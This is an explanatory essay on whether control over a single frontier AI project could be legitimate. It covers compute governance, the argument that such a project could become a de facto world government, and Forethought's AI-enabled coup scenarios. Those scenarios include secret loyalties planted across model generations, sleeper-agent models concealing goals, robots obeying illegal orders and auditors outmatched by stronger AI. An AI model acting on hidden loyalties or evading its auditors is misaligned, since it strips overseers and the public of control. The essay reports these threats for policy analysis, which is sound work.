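# The legitimacy of control over a single AI development project

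## What a single AI project is and who would control it

A single AI project is a proposed arrangement in which only one organisation may train the most capable AI systems, either within a bloc of countries or across the whole world. A government might run it alone, with private companies, or with other governments under a treaty. No such project exists as of December 2026, and several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to build these systems. Whoever controlled a single project would hold a power that no company or ministry has today. The dispute over its legitimacy is about what, if anything, could give a person or body the moral right to exercise that power.

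The systems in question are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many proposals concern a later stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Definitions of AGI vary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every cognitive area. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) reserves the word for systems that substantially surpass humanity "in all strategically relevant activities".

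In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one. A federal "Super Intelligence" programme may therefore involve ordinary software.

### Why one project is conceivable

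A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer has the network predict what comes next in huge quantities of text and other data, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Further training turns this predictor into a system that follows instructions and carries out tasks. Pre-training uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and until now developers have improved their models largely by using more of this computing power, or "compute".

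According to Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) with about 2×10²¹ arithmetic operations and GPT-4 (2023) with about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Belfield, writing in September 2024, thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of electricity (roughly the demand of a city of a million people) and cumulative investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

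Costs like these leave few organisations able to compete, which makes it conceivable to pool everything in one place. They also make it possible to police everyone else, because a data centre that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide and the chips come through a very narrow supply chain. According to Belfield, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. A government that wanted to keep outsiders from training frontier models could cut off their chips. It could also check on the chips already sold. In one scheme that Belfield describes, auditors send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn only whether the chip is busy, not what it computes.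 Trade restrictions would put pressure on other countries, since those without certified rules of their own could not import advanced chips.

All of this assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous concentrations of hardware. Belfield says the case weakens if developers find much more efficient algorithms or learn to spread one training run across many sites. Even if neither happens suddenly, ordinary progress in algorithms lowers the compute needed to reach any given level of ability. A ban enforced through chips would probably work best at the frontier and worst against people reproducing what frontier systems could do a few years earlier.

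### What counts as "single"

A project is single when nobody else does pre-training. Regulating several developers, however strictly, does not meet that test. Under Belfield's plan for domestic rules, companies would tell the government about large training runs in advance, report on their security, disclose big data centres and share the results of safety tests. In time, regulators might approve or refuse each run. Even under the toughest version of this regime, several organisations would still have their own models and staff. The regulator could stop a model from being created, but it would have no model of its own to command.

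The line is drawn at pre-training because rival developers check one another's power, and licensing leaves those rivals in place. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an analysis of the strategic effects of centralising, points out that without competing projects, fewer people have both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Competitors also have a much stronger commercial reason than a lone project to sell their best systems widely.

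Some arrangements look like several projects but still count as one under this definition. Forethought suggests that a central project could let many companies fine-tune its models (train them a little further for particular uses) and compete to sell the results. Every product would still be built on one organisation's model, which that organisation could change or withdraw. Similarly, teams inside a project may compete, but they all answer to the same leadership.

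The meaning of "single" also depends on geographic scope, and people who argue about "one project" sometimes have different scopes in mind. Forethought asks about one *Western* project, with Chinese developers continuing outside it. Such a project would have a monopoly in the West but still be racing against developers abroad, whereas a worldwide project would have no competitors.

### Owner, operator, funder and principal

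The question of who would control a single AI project covers several roles. The owner holds legal title to the company, the data centres or the trained weights. The operator employs the researchers and runs the training. The funder provides the money. The principal is the person or body whose instructions the project's staff and the AI they build must ultimately follow. The definition includes the AI because developers train models to rank some people's instructions above others', and the principal's rank highest.

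A project's owner, operator, funder and principal can be four different parties. Suppose ten countries sign a treaty and set up a body that owns the data centres and the weights. An American company trains the models under contract, and a sovereign wealth fund from a country outside the treaty puts up the money. An American emergency statute allows the US president to direct any training run on American soil, and the president later uses it. The treaty body is then the owner, the company is the operator, the fund is the funder and the president is the principal, regardless of who is in charge under the treaty.

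In current politics, too, a government's control over AI development need not match its ownership of AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has reportedly floated the idea that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds five per cent of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relaying a Financial Times report). That stake would bring dividends and a few votes, but not the power to decide what the companies train. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a government might also use emergency economic powers to take up so much of the chip supply that no one outside its project could do a frontier training run. It could do this without formally nationalising any company, though lawyers dispute how far those powers reach.

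The three forms of project tend to distribute the roles as follows.

| Form | Owner | Operator | Funder | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run project | The state | A government agency or a contractor | Taxpayers | The head of government, perhaps subject to a board's veto |
| Public-private partnership | Companies, or companies and the state jointly | Mostly the companies | Investors and taxpayers | Whoever the contract names, unless a law overrides it |
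| Consortium of states | The member states jointly | An international laboratory or contracted companies | The members, often in unequal shares | A council of members on paper, possibly the strongest member in practice |

A state could create a state-run project by nationalising its existing developers or by starting a new project of its own; Barnett and Scher list both routes. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme on that model to acquire AGI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison is still useful for the narrow question of how roles can be divided. The US government owned the wartime plants and paid for them, but the University of California ran the Los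 Alamos laboratory and the chemical company DuPont ran the plutonium works at Hanford.

The design of a state-run project can split the role of principal, making it less obvious who controls the project. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, proposes a board of technical experts for use if it does. Congress would give the board binding authority to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or widening a system's permissions, so the president could not take such a step over the board's objection. The executive branch would presumably still give orders to models the board had already approved. Which of these powers mattered more would depend on how much the approved models could already do.

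In a public-private partnership, control depends on a contract, which can change. Barnett and Scher ask how a partnership originally meant to keep the United States ahead might turn into a fully nationalised project, for instance once the government wanted a decisive advantage over other countries. A company that joined as the government's partner could end up taking its orders. A partnership is also not necessarily a single project. The Genesis Mission, which the US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents as its flagship programme for science, joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and national laboratories, but it does not give one organisation the sole right to train frontier models.

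A consortium is a project that several states own and oversee under a treaty. Belfield's version combines this with a partnership in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs with companies at highly secure facilities. It would begin with a pilot, and investment would grow if the pilot went well. The remaining projects would be merged into it only at a late stage, so for most of its life it would be one developer among several. Belfield expects it to be more legitimate than a project led by large technology companies or by one state. How much more legitimate depends on who controls it, which is unclear because "US-led" could mean that the United States chairs the meetings or that it makes the decisions.

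### Where things stand in December 2026

*President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (ABC News, 2026) describes the force, announced in October, as a way to coordinate the federal government's efforts, so it is not a central project, though its name suggests one. Technology executives signed a separate accord around the time of the September order renaming AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), but an accord among several developers does not combine them into one project.

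Open calls for nationalisation have grown louder. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column of 30 October, likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not hold. Many readers took this for a plan to bail the companies out, and three days later Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied that the owners should get nothing and called the matter "a sovereignty question". Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders had made a similar proposal in August for almost the opposite reason. In a Guardian article summarised in InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, they suggested that the United States consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies prove commercially unviable, because the laboratories would be valuable to society even if their business model failed.

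Neither proposal would by itself create a single project. A government could own OpenAI and Anthropic and run them as rivals, while Google and others kept training their own models. To create a single project, it would have to merge the companies it took over and stop the others from training models. Even then, it would have a monopoly only within its own country, and Schneier and Sanders themselves think Chinese developers' open models may be only months behind those of the leading American laboratories.

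Opposition to government control is just as open. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, June 2026) rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and a "soft" kind in which the state takes equity or a share of profits. Thierer's main argument is that markets discover which ideas work by letting firms try many of them, and that officials who part-own the firms would end up choosing instead. On this view, taxes and generally applicable regulation could deal with the risks. If the argument about discovery is right, it also counts against any single project, including one entirely in private hands, but much less against a government that holds a small passive stake in each of five competing companies.

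Politicians in Washington have mostly been discussing such stakes. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reported in June that Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders had both shown interest in them. Sanders has argued for public ownership of half of the large AI companies. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), mocked Trump's supporters for handing the government shares in private firms after years of calling Democrats socialists.

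Sanders is also pressing for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, which is quite different from ownership. On 2 December he declared AI a national emergency in a speech that had no legal force, and promised to reintroduce a bill that would do both. The bill has been in a Senate committee since September, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). A pause would leave no frontier projects, rather than one. Even so, Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt and consider a US national project unacceptably dangerous, observe that export controls on chips and tight security around model weights would serve either policy.

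## Why controlling the project could amount to governing

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, meaning a body that decides what happens everywhere although nobody chose it for that role. This power would go beyond a monopoly's ability to overcharge its customers. MacAskill and Hadshar describe the piece as work in progress and hold its policy conclusions weakly.

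### The world government argument

The argument has four steps.

1. The project's principal decides whose instructions its AI follows.
2. The AI takes over AI research, and progress speeds up until the project has superintelligence.
3. The project's lead over everyone else becomes decisive.
4. Nobody stops the project in time.

Developers train a model to follow a written document, called a model specification or a constitution, that says how the AI should behave and whose instructions take priority. No document covers every case, so someone has to interpret it and someone has to approve changes. MacAskill and Hadshar think the most obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to do both. The board would then control the AI and the later systems that the AI helps to build.

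This is the least demanding step, since companies already write such documents for the models they sell, but it assumes that the training works. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that people could lose control of a superintelligence altogether, in which case no board would be in charge. It matters less whether the board has the final say, because a president or chief executive who could overrule it would have the same power over the AI and would share it with fewer people.

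The speed-up would come from a feedback loop in which AI that can do AI research helps to build better AI, which does the research faster. A large and rapid version of this is called an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Hadshar think a big enough one would give the project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and sabotage anyone else's attempt at superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar call all this speculative and say it depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much the project needs from outsiders during it.

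Whether anyone could intervene depends on who runs the project. A company is the easiest to stop, because its government has far more force, can watch what the company is doing and can take it over. Only other states could try to stop a state-run project, by threatening war or withholding chip-making components until it shared the weights. A consortium of states would be harder still to stop, because it would have more military power, might contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. Including more countries would give more of them a say, which is why some people favour a consortium, but it would also leave fewer outsiders able to resist if the project went wrong.

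If all four steps hold, at some point the project determines what happens next for the world. It might give power back, for instance by publishing the weights or handing them to political leaders, but MacAskill and Hadshar point out that even this would be the project's choice.

They don't estimate the probability of the whole chain. As an illustration, if each of the four steps had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 24 per cent. So someone can find every step plausible and still think a de facto world government is unlikely, though too likely to ignore.

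### Taking power from inside

Taking over one country would require a much smaller lead than dominating the world, and the people best placed to try would be those at the top of the project or of the state that runs it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help them, even in an established democracy.

One risk is an AI workforce that openly answers to a leader. In one scenario, an army facing a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers, and nobody needs to be planning a coup at that point. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't settle which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out illegal orders.

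AI could also have a hidden loyalty. A chief executive who had replaced the research staff with obedient AI could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would do the same to its successor, until systems with that loyalty reached the army. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Davidson and colleagues say such deception was still easy to detect in 2025 and took a lot of technical work to produce. They expect it to become easier to produce and perhaps much harder to detect, partly because auditors may have weaker AI than the project they inspect.

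A leader could also keep the best AI from everyone else. Today many employees of AI companies can use models with few safety restrictions, and the public gets a restricted version some months later. Once models became dangerous enough, the project would have good reasons to limit access, but its head and a few senior officials might exempt themselves. Someone with sole access to superhuman hacking ability could disable part of an automated army and seize the rest. Even without automated weapons, that person could use AI to plan propaganda, win over allies and find legal ways around constitutional limits.

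The three routes can combine. In another of their scenarios, a US government project founded in 2030 centralises all frontier development. Its director replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him and has it plant a secret loyalty in every later system. He ends up commanding the combat robots that surround the White House.

Until now, anyone seizing or holding power has needed other people. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to carry out orders and workers have to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where discontent spread so widely after a military coup that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government. They needed the rest of the country to cooperate, and soldiers are part of the society they are trying to rule. With capable enough AI, Davidson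 says, a regime could replace the people who would not cooperate.

The need for cooperation also shapes how coups begin. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that plotters succeed by convincing the armed forces that everyone else has already joined, which is why they capture radio stations. Convincing them is very hard in the United States, because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be. Robot soldiers would have whatever loyalties their developers gave them, and Davidson thinks current law might allow developers to make them simply follow the commander-in-chief. If a tenth of the robots secretly served the plotters and the rest had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, that tenth could be enough to carry out a coup.

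Human staff are not a very reliable check. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out with human help, though the plotters had to win that help and keep it. AI could in principle be a better safeguard than people if its developers trained it to refuse unlawful orders, which the coup report recommends among other precautions. But the principal makes the final decision about what the developers train it to do.

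None of these routes requires a single project, but Davidson and colleagues think having one would raise the risk significantly. If several developers have similar abilities, an army can buy from more than one of them, and an auditor can use one company's AI to examine another's. All three routes also require AI far more capable than anything available when they wrote in April 2025, so the pace of progress matters here too.

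### How fast AI is improving

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR examined research at the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

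The size of the speed-up is quite uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Much also depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

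If the doubling is real, the change in researchers' work must be much larger. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) derives this from the public version of the assessment. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project.) In this model, capability is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

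Better algorithms in turn require both labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, and making research 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that this speedup takes ten times the labour today. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

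By the same arithmetic, ten times the labour yields only about twice the progress because chips are scarce. A single project that pooled several companies' chips would ease the shortage. On Cotra's assumption, tripling the chips available for experiments would make algorithmic research about 1.7 times as fast without adding any labour. This supports the world government argument, though it leaves out any loss of competition and general upheaval that a merger would cause.

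There is a serious case that automating AI research will not set off a runaway feedback loop. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take such automation seriously but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. They had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation.

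These results are compatible with METR's, which mostly concern well-defined tasks. Research at Anthropic could be going twice as fast while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. If AI does not learn to do this work, the loop can only run as fast as those people can work. The project's leader also could not yet dismiss the research staff without damaging the project, so they would remain a check on the leader.

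### How large a lead one project could gain

A fast project gains no decisive advantage if its rivals are just as fast, and the leading developers are now very close. In late October, according to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1. The leader can also vary by subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 points to 167. A month later, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still level.

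Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind closed ones. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models score about as well as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

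Measuring a lead in months can be misleading. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months later. If progress doubles in speed for both, the rival is still six months behind, but those six months now contain a year's worth of progress at the old rate. At ten times the speed, they would contain five years' worth. So a lead that looks harmless today could become dangerous without getting any longer. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the leader might also lengthen its lead by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

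The bigger difficulty is that today's race involves several projects. A single project would absorb or shut down rivals that are now roughly level, so their current closeness is weak evidence of how far ahead it would be. Chinese developers would remain outside a Western project, but even they might fall further behind if export controls tightened. Davidson and colleagues think centralisation by a government could create a lead of many years. Rendall and colleagues, however, cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Anthropic evidently thinks its secrets would be useful to others, since METR quotes the company as saying that the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

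A lead in AI would still have to be turned into power. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of social change to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. Similarly, even an excellent weapon design has to go through procurement and production before an army can use it.

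Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could locate a rival's submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile shield that stops every missile. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon replies that nuclear powers could defeat such attempts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, "complete world domination" is probably out of reach while other countries keep their deterrents.

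These objections apply most strongly to the idea that a project could automate the world economy and build an army within months. They apply less to hacking, surveillance and propaganda, which mostly use existing equipment. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so someone taking over a single country might not need to transform its economy first. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. That is reasonable while companies compete to sell them, but a single project could choose to restrict access.

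Outsiders would also have to notice the danger in time. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why states might not attack a rival's project: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think a state might take the risk anyway if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. But outsiders might not be able to tell. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold by then. The public learned of this judgement almost four months after that date, even though the company had given outside inspectors unusual access. A secret state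 project could probably conceal much more.

The evidence from 2026 makes it considerably more believable that AI will speed up AI research. There is much weaker evidence that a project could turn the resulting lead into control of the world, so it is possible, but far from established, that a project could become a de facto world government.

### What the principal would control anyway

Even if the sceptics are right that research will speed up only moderately, institutions will adapt slowly and nuclear deterrence will hold, the principal of a single project would still control the only lawful source of new frontier models, at least within the project's territory. A great many people would have to accept the principal's decisions. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster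 than it has for any other transformative technology.

The principal would decide who gets access to each model, when, and at what price. If the government's hackers had a new model six months before the banks did, the banks would be exposed for those six months. The principal would also set the project's priorities. Computing power spent on weapons research is not available for medicine, and no competing laboratory would exist to take up the neglected work.

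Control over the AI's behaviour would affect ordinary life the most. A few lines in the model specification could determine whether the AI helps a journalist investigate the project, how it describes a disputed election, or whether it reports a user to the police. A legislature that wants to change how people behave has to pass a law and rely on officials and courts to apply it, whereas the principal could change the AI for all its users at once, with no vote and hardly any staff.

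Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already make decisions like these for their own models. But someone who dislikes one company's rules can switch to another, and a company whose models refuse too many reasonable requests loses customers. Under a single project, people would mostly lose the option to switch. The principal would make rules that people could not easily escape, for something many of them relied on, which is much of what governments do. This would require only useful AI and a ban on anyone else training it, not an intelligence explosion or a decisive strategic advantage.

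The strength of this control would depend on the project's scope. Users of a Western project could still turn to Chinese open-weight models, perhaps half a year behind, unless their governments banned those too. Under a worldwide project, their only alternatives would be models downloaded before it began, which would become less useful every year.

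## What makes authority legitimate

Authority is the claimed right to make decisions that bind others, and it is legitimate when whoever claims it has the moral right to make those decisions. Governments claim authority to make rules that people cannot easily escape, and philosophers have long argued about when that authority is legitimate.

To compare the theories, suppose a small group of engineers builds AGI before anyone else. They use it to disable every other frontier training run in the world, without injuring anyone, and from then on they alone decide what the AI does and for whom. They decide well, so medicine improves quickly, prices fall, and every adult on Earth gets a yearly payment that leaves them richer than before. No election, statute or treaty put the engineers in charge, and nobody can remove them. Do they have the right to stop everyone else from training frontier AI,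 and does anyone have a duty to comply?

### Legality and effectiveness

An authority is lawful if it came to power and governs under the accepted rules of its state. The benevolent project probably isn't lawful, since disabling other people's computers is a crime in most countries. But a frightened parliament could pass a statute approving everything the engineers had done. That would make the project lawful without giving anyone much more reason to respect it. A statute adds more to a project's legitimacy when the legislature had the right to pass it and was free to refuse, so judging the project's legitimacy by its legality means judging the legislature too.

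The benevolent project is certainly effective. Philosophers call a body that keeps order and whose rules people generally obey a *de facto* authority. Thomas Hobbes thought legitimacy required little more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that a ruler who gains power by threats is as legitimate as one whom people choose, as long as the ruler protects them. The engineers would easily meet that standard, but so would any competent conqueror, which is why most later philosophers have required more.

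### Perceived legitimacy

The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean something observable, people's belief that a regime has the right to rule. People who hold this belief tend to obey without being bribed or threatened. Weber traced it to three sources: long tradition, faith in a particular leader, and trust in legal rules. A new AI project would have no tradition, so it would have to depend on an admired founder or on a law.

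No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have included a question on who should direct a single AI project. The closest questions are about disputes between governments and companies. In a June survey of 1,690 US adults, reported in Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 49 per cent said the government should have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, and 15 per cent said the companies should. Likely voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 per cent to 24 per cent in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

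Public opinion looks different when the dispute is about surveillance and weapons. The think tank ITIF commissioned a poll in February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of adults thought companies should be able to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29 per cent would make companies give the military full access. Taken together, these polls may mean that many Americans want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model and companies to be able to refuse a dangerous order. If the government ran the only project, there would be no independent company to refuse such orders.

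Neither AI companies nor the US government has much public trust. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a CBS News poll in May, most people doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. About eight in ten want the US government to keep AI under human control, but *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few think either party is better at handling AI and that 67 per cent disapprove of Trump's record on it.

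The best international evidence comes from a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, conducted in December 2025 and reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026). Respondents chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People preferred government to company authority and international to national rules, but each of these preferences shifted choices by only about three percentage points, compared with 12 for safety over innovation. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. A consortium of states would therefore have the least popular support in China and the United States, the two countries it would most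 need. Even this evidence is indirect, because someone who wants international rules for AI might oppose an international body that builds it.

Better polling could not settle whether a project was legitimate. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, objects that if believing a state legitimate were enough to make it so, a state could become legitimate by indoctrinating its people. People have often come to feel that they owe obedience to whoever holds irresistible power over them. This is a serious worry about the benevolent project, because its AI would answer most people's questions about politics, including questions about the project. If approval rose to 95 per cent, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the project had earned that approval or manufactured it. Unpopularity doesn't prove illegitimacy either, since lies can turn people against a government.

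### Being useful and having a right to rule

In Simmons's view, the best argument for the benevolent project, that it does so much good, bears on whether that type of project is justified rather than on whether this particular one is legitimate. A type of state is justified if it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. A particular state is legitimate if it has the exclusive right to impose duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to coerce those who don't. It holds that right against particular people, so the right has to come from something that has happened between the state and each of them.

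Simmons compares the state to a business. A firm may be efficient, generous and good for its town, but that doesn't entitle it to bill people who never became its customers. Similarly, a neighbour who repairs your roof without asking has done you a favour and may deserve thanks, but doesn't gain the right to tell you how to live. The engineers' yearly payments are the same kind of favour on a very large scale.

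Simmons is prepared to accept that people have a general duty to support good institutions. Such a duty would give everyone a reason not to sabotage the benevolent project. But it would apply equally to every good institution, so if two equally benevolent projects existed, it could not explain why anyone had to obey one rather than the other.

Immanuel Kant did not separate justification from legitimacy. He argued that nobody's rights are secure without a state, so everyone has a duty to live under one, and that this duty is enough to bind them to the state they have. A defender of the benevolent project could likewise argue that nobody is safe while rivals race towards superintelligence, so everyone must accept a single project. Simmons replies to Kant that a duty to enter some state does not by itself create a duty to obey the laws of a particular one. That reply is weaker when only one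 candidate exists, but here the engineers are the only candidate because they disabled all the others.

None of this makes it wrong to stop a dangerous training run. Even a private citizen may stop a neighbour from releasing a deadly virus. But that permission would cover only runs that really endanger others, so it would not give the engineers a right to forbid harmless ones or to decide what everybody's AI may say.

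### Consent

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke starts from the idea that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody is born under anyone else's political power. He concludes that people come under a government only by consenting to it, and that the government keeps its right to rule only while it follows the terms of their agreement and natural law, the moral rules that bind everyone even without a state. Simmons adds that consent has to be free and informed.

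The benevolent project has no such agreement. The engineers might answer that billions of people have taken the money, and Locke argued that people tacitly consent to a government by enjoying its benefits. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, objects that someone could then consent without realising it, which defeats the purpose of letting people decide whether to be under an authority. Clicking "accept" on the AI's terms of service is deliberate, but agreeing to use a product is very different from agreeing to be ruled by its maker. The choice is also not very free if the alternative is to go without frontier AI.

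Actual consent is too strict a test of legitimacy. David Hume pointed out that states have almost always begun in violence, and hardly anyone alive has agreed to be governed by theirs. The test would make the benevolent project illegitimate, but also nearly every government that might want to regulate it or take it over, so it isn't much help in choosing between the project and a government.

### The service conception and rule by experts

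The benevolent project has its strongest claim to legitimacy under Joseph Raz's account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz thought that authority exists to serve the people under it. Its orders should rest on reasons they already have, and it is legitimate if they would act on those reasons better by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. A legitimate order replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than adding one more reason to weigh.

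Suppose a laboratory manager badly wants to avoid helping anyone make a biological weapon but cannot tell which training data would be dangerous, while the engineers can. The manager will do better by following the engineers' rule, so on Raz's account they have authority over that decision even though nobody chose them. Their authority does not automatically extend to how the manager should vote or bring up children, since they may know nothing useful about either. The yearly payment is irrelevant, because receiving money from someone doesn't mean you would act better by obeying them.

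Many philosophers think Raz's account of authority leaves out something about who gives the orders. Scott Hershovitz objects that an authority on Raz's model can stand entirely above its subjects, whereas in a democracy there is no sharp line between the people who make binding decisions and the people they bind. The title of Himma's paper, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, is a popular version of the complaint.

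A more practical difficulty is that people have to be able to recognise good orders. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that an expert's directives lose their point if identifying them reliably is as hard as working out what to do oneself. In a society with many different values, people may also have reason to follow different experts. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that Raz's test requires subjects to assess an authority's track record, which they may be unable to do if its abilities far exceed their own. Rost is writing about rule by a superintelligent AI, but human engineers with sole access to one would create much the same problem. Outsiders could see that they themselves had become richer, but could not easily tell whether another policy would have been better or whether the engineers were hiding something.

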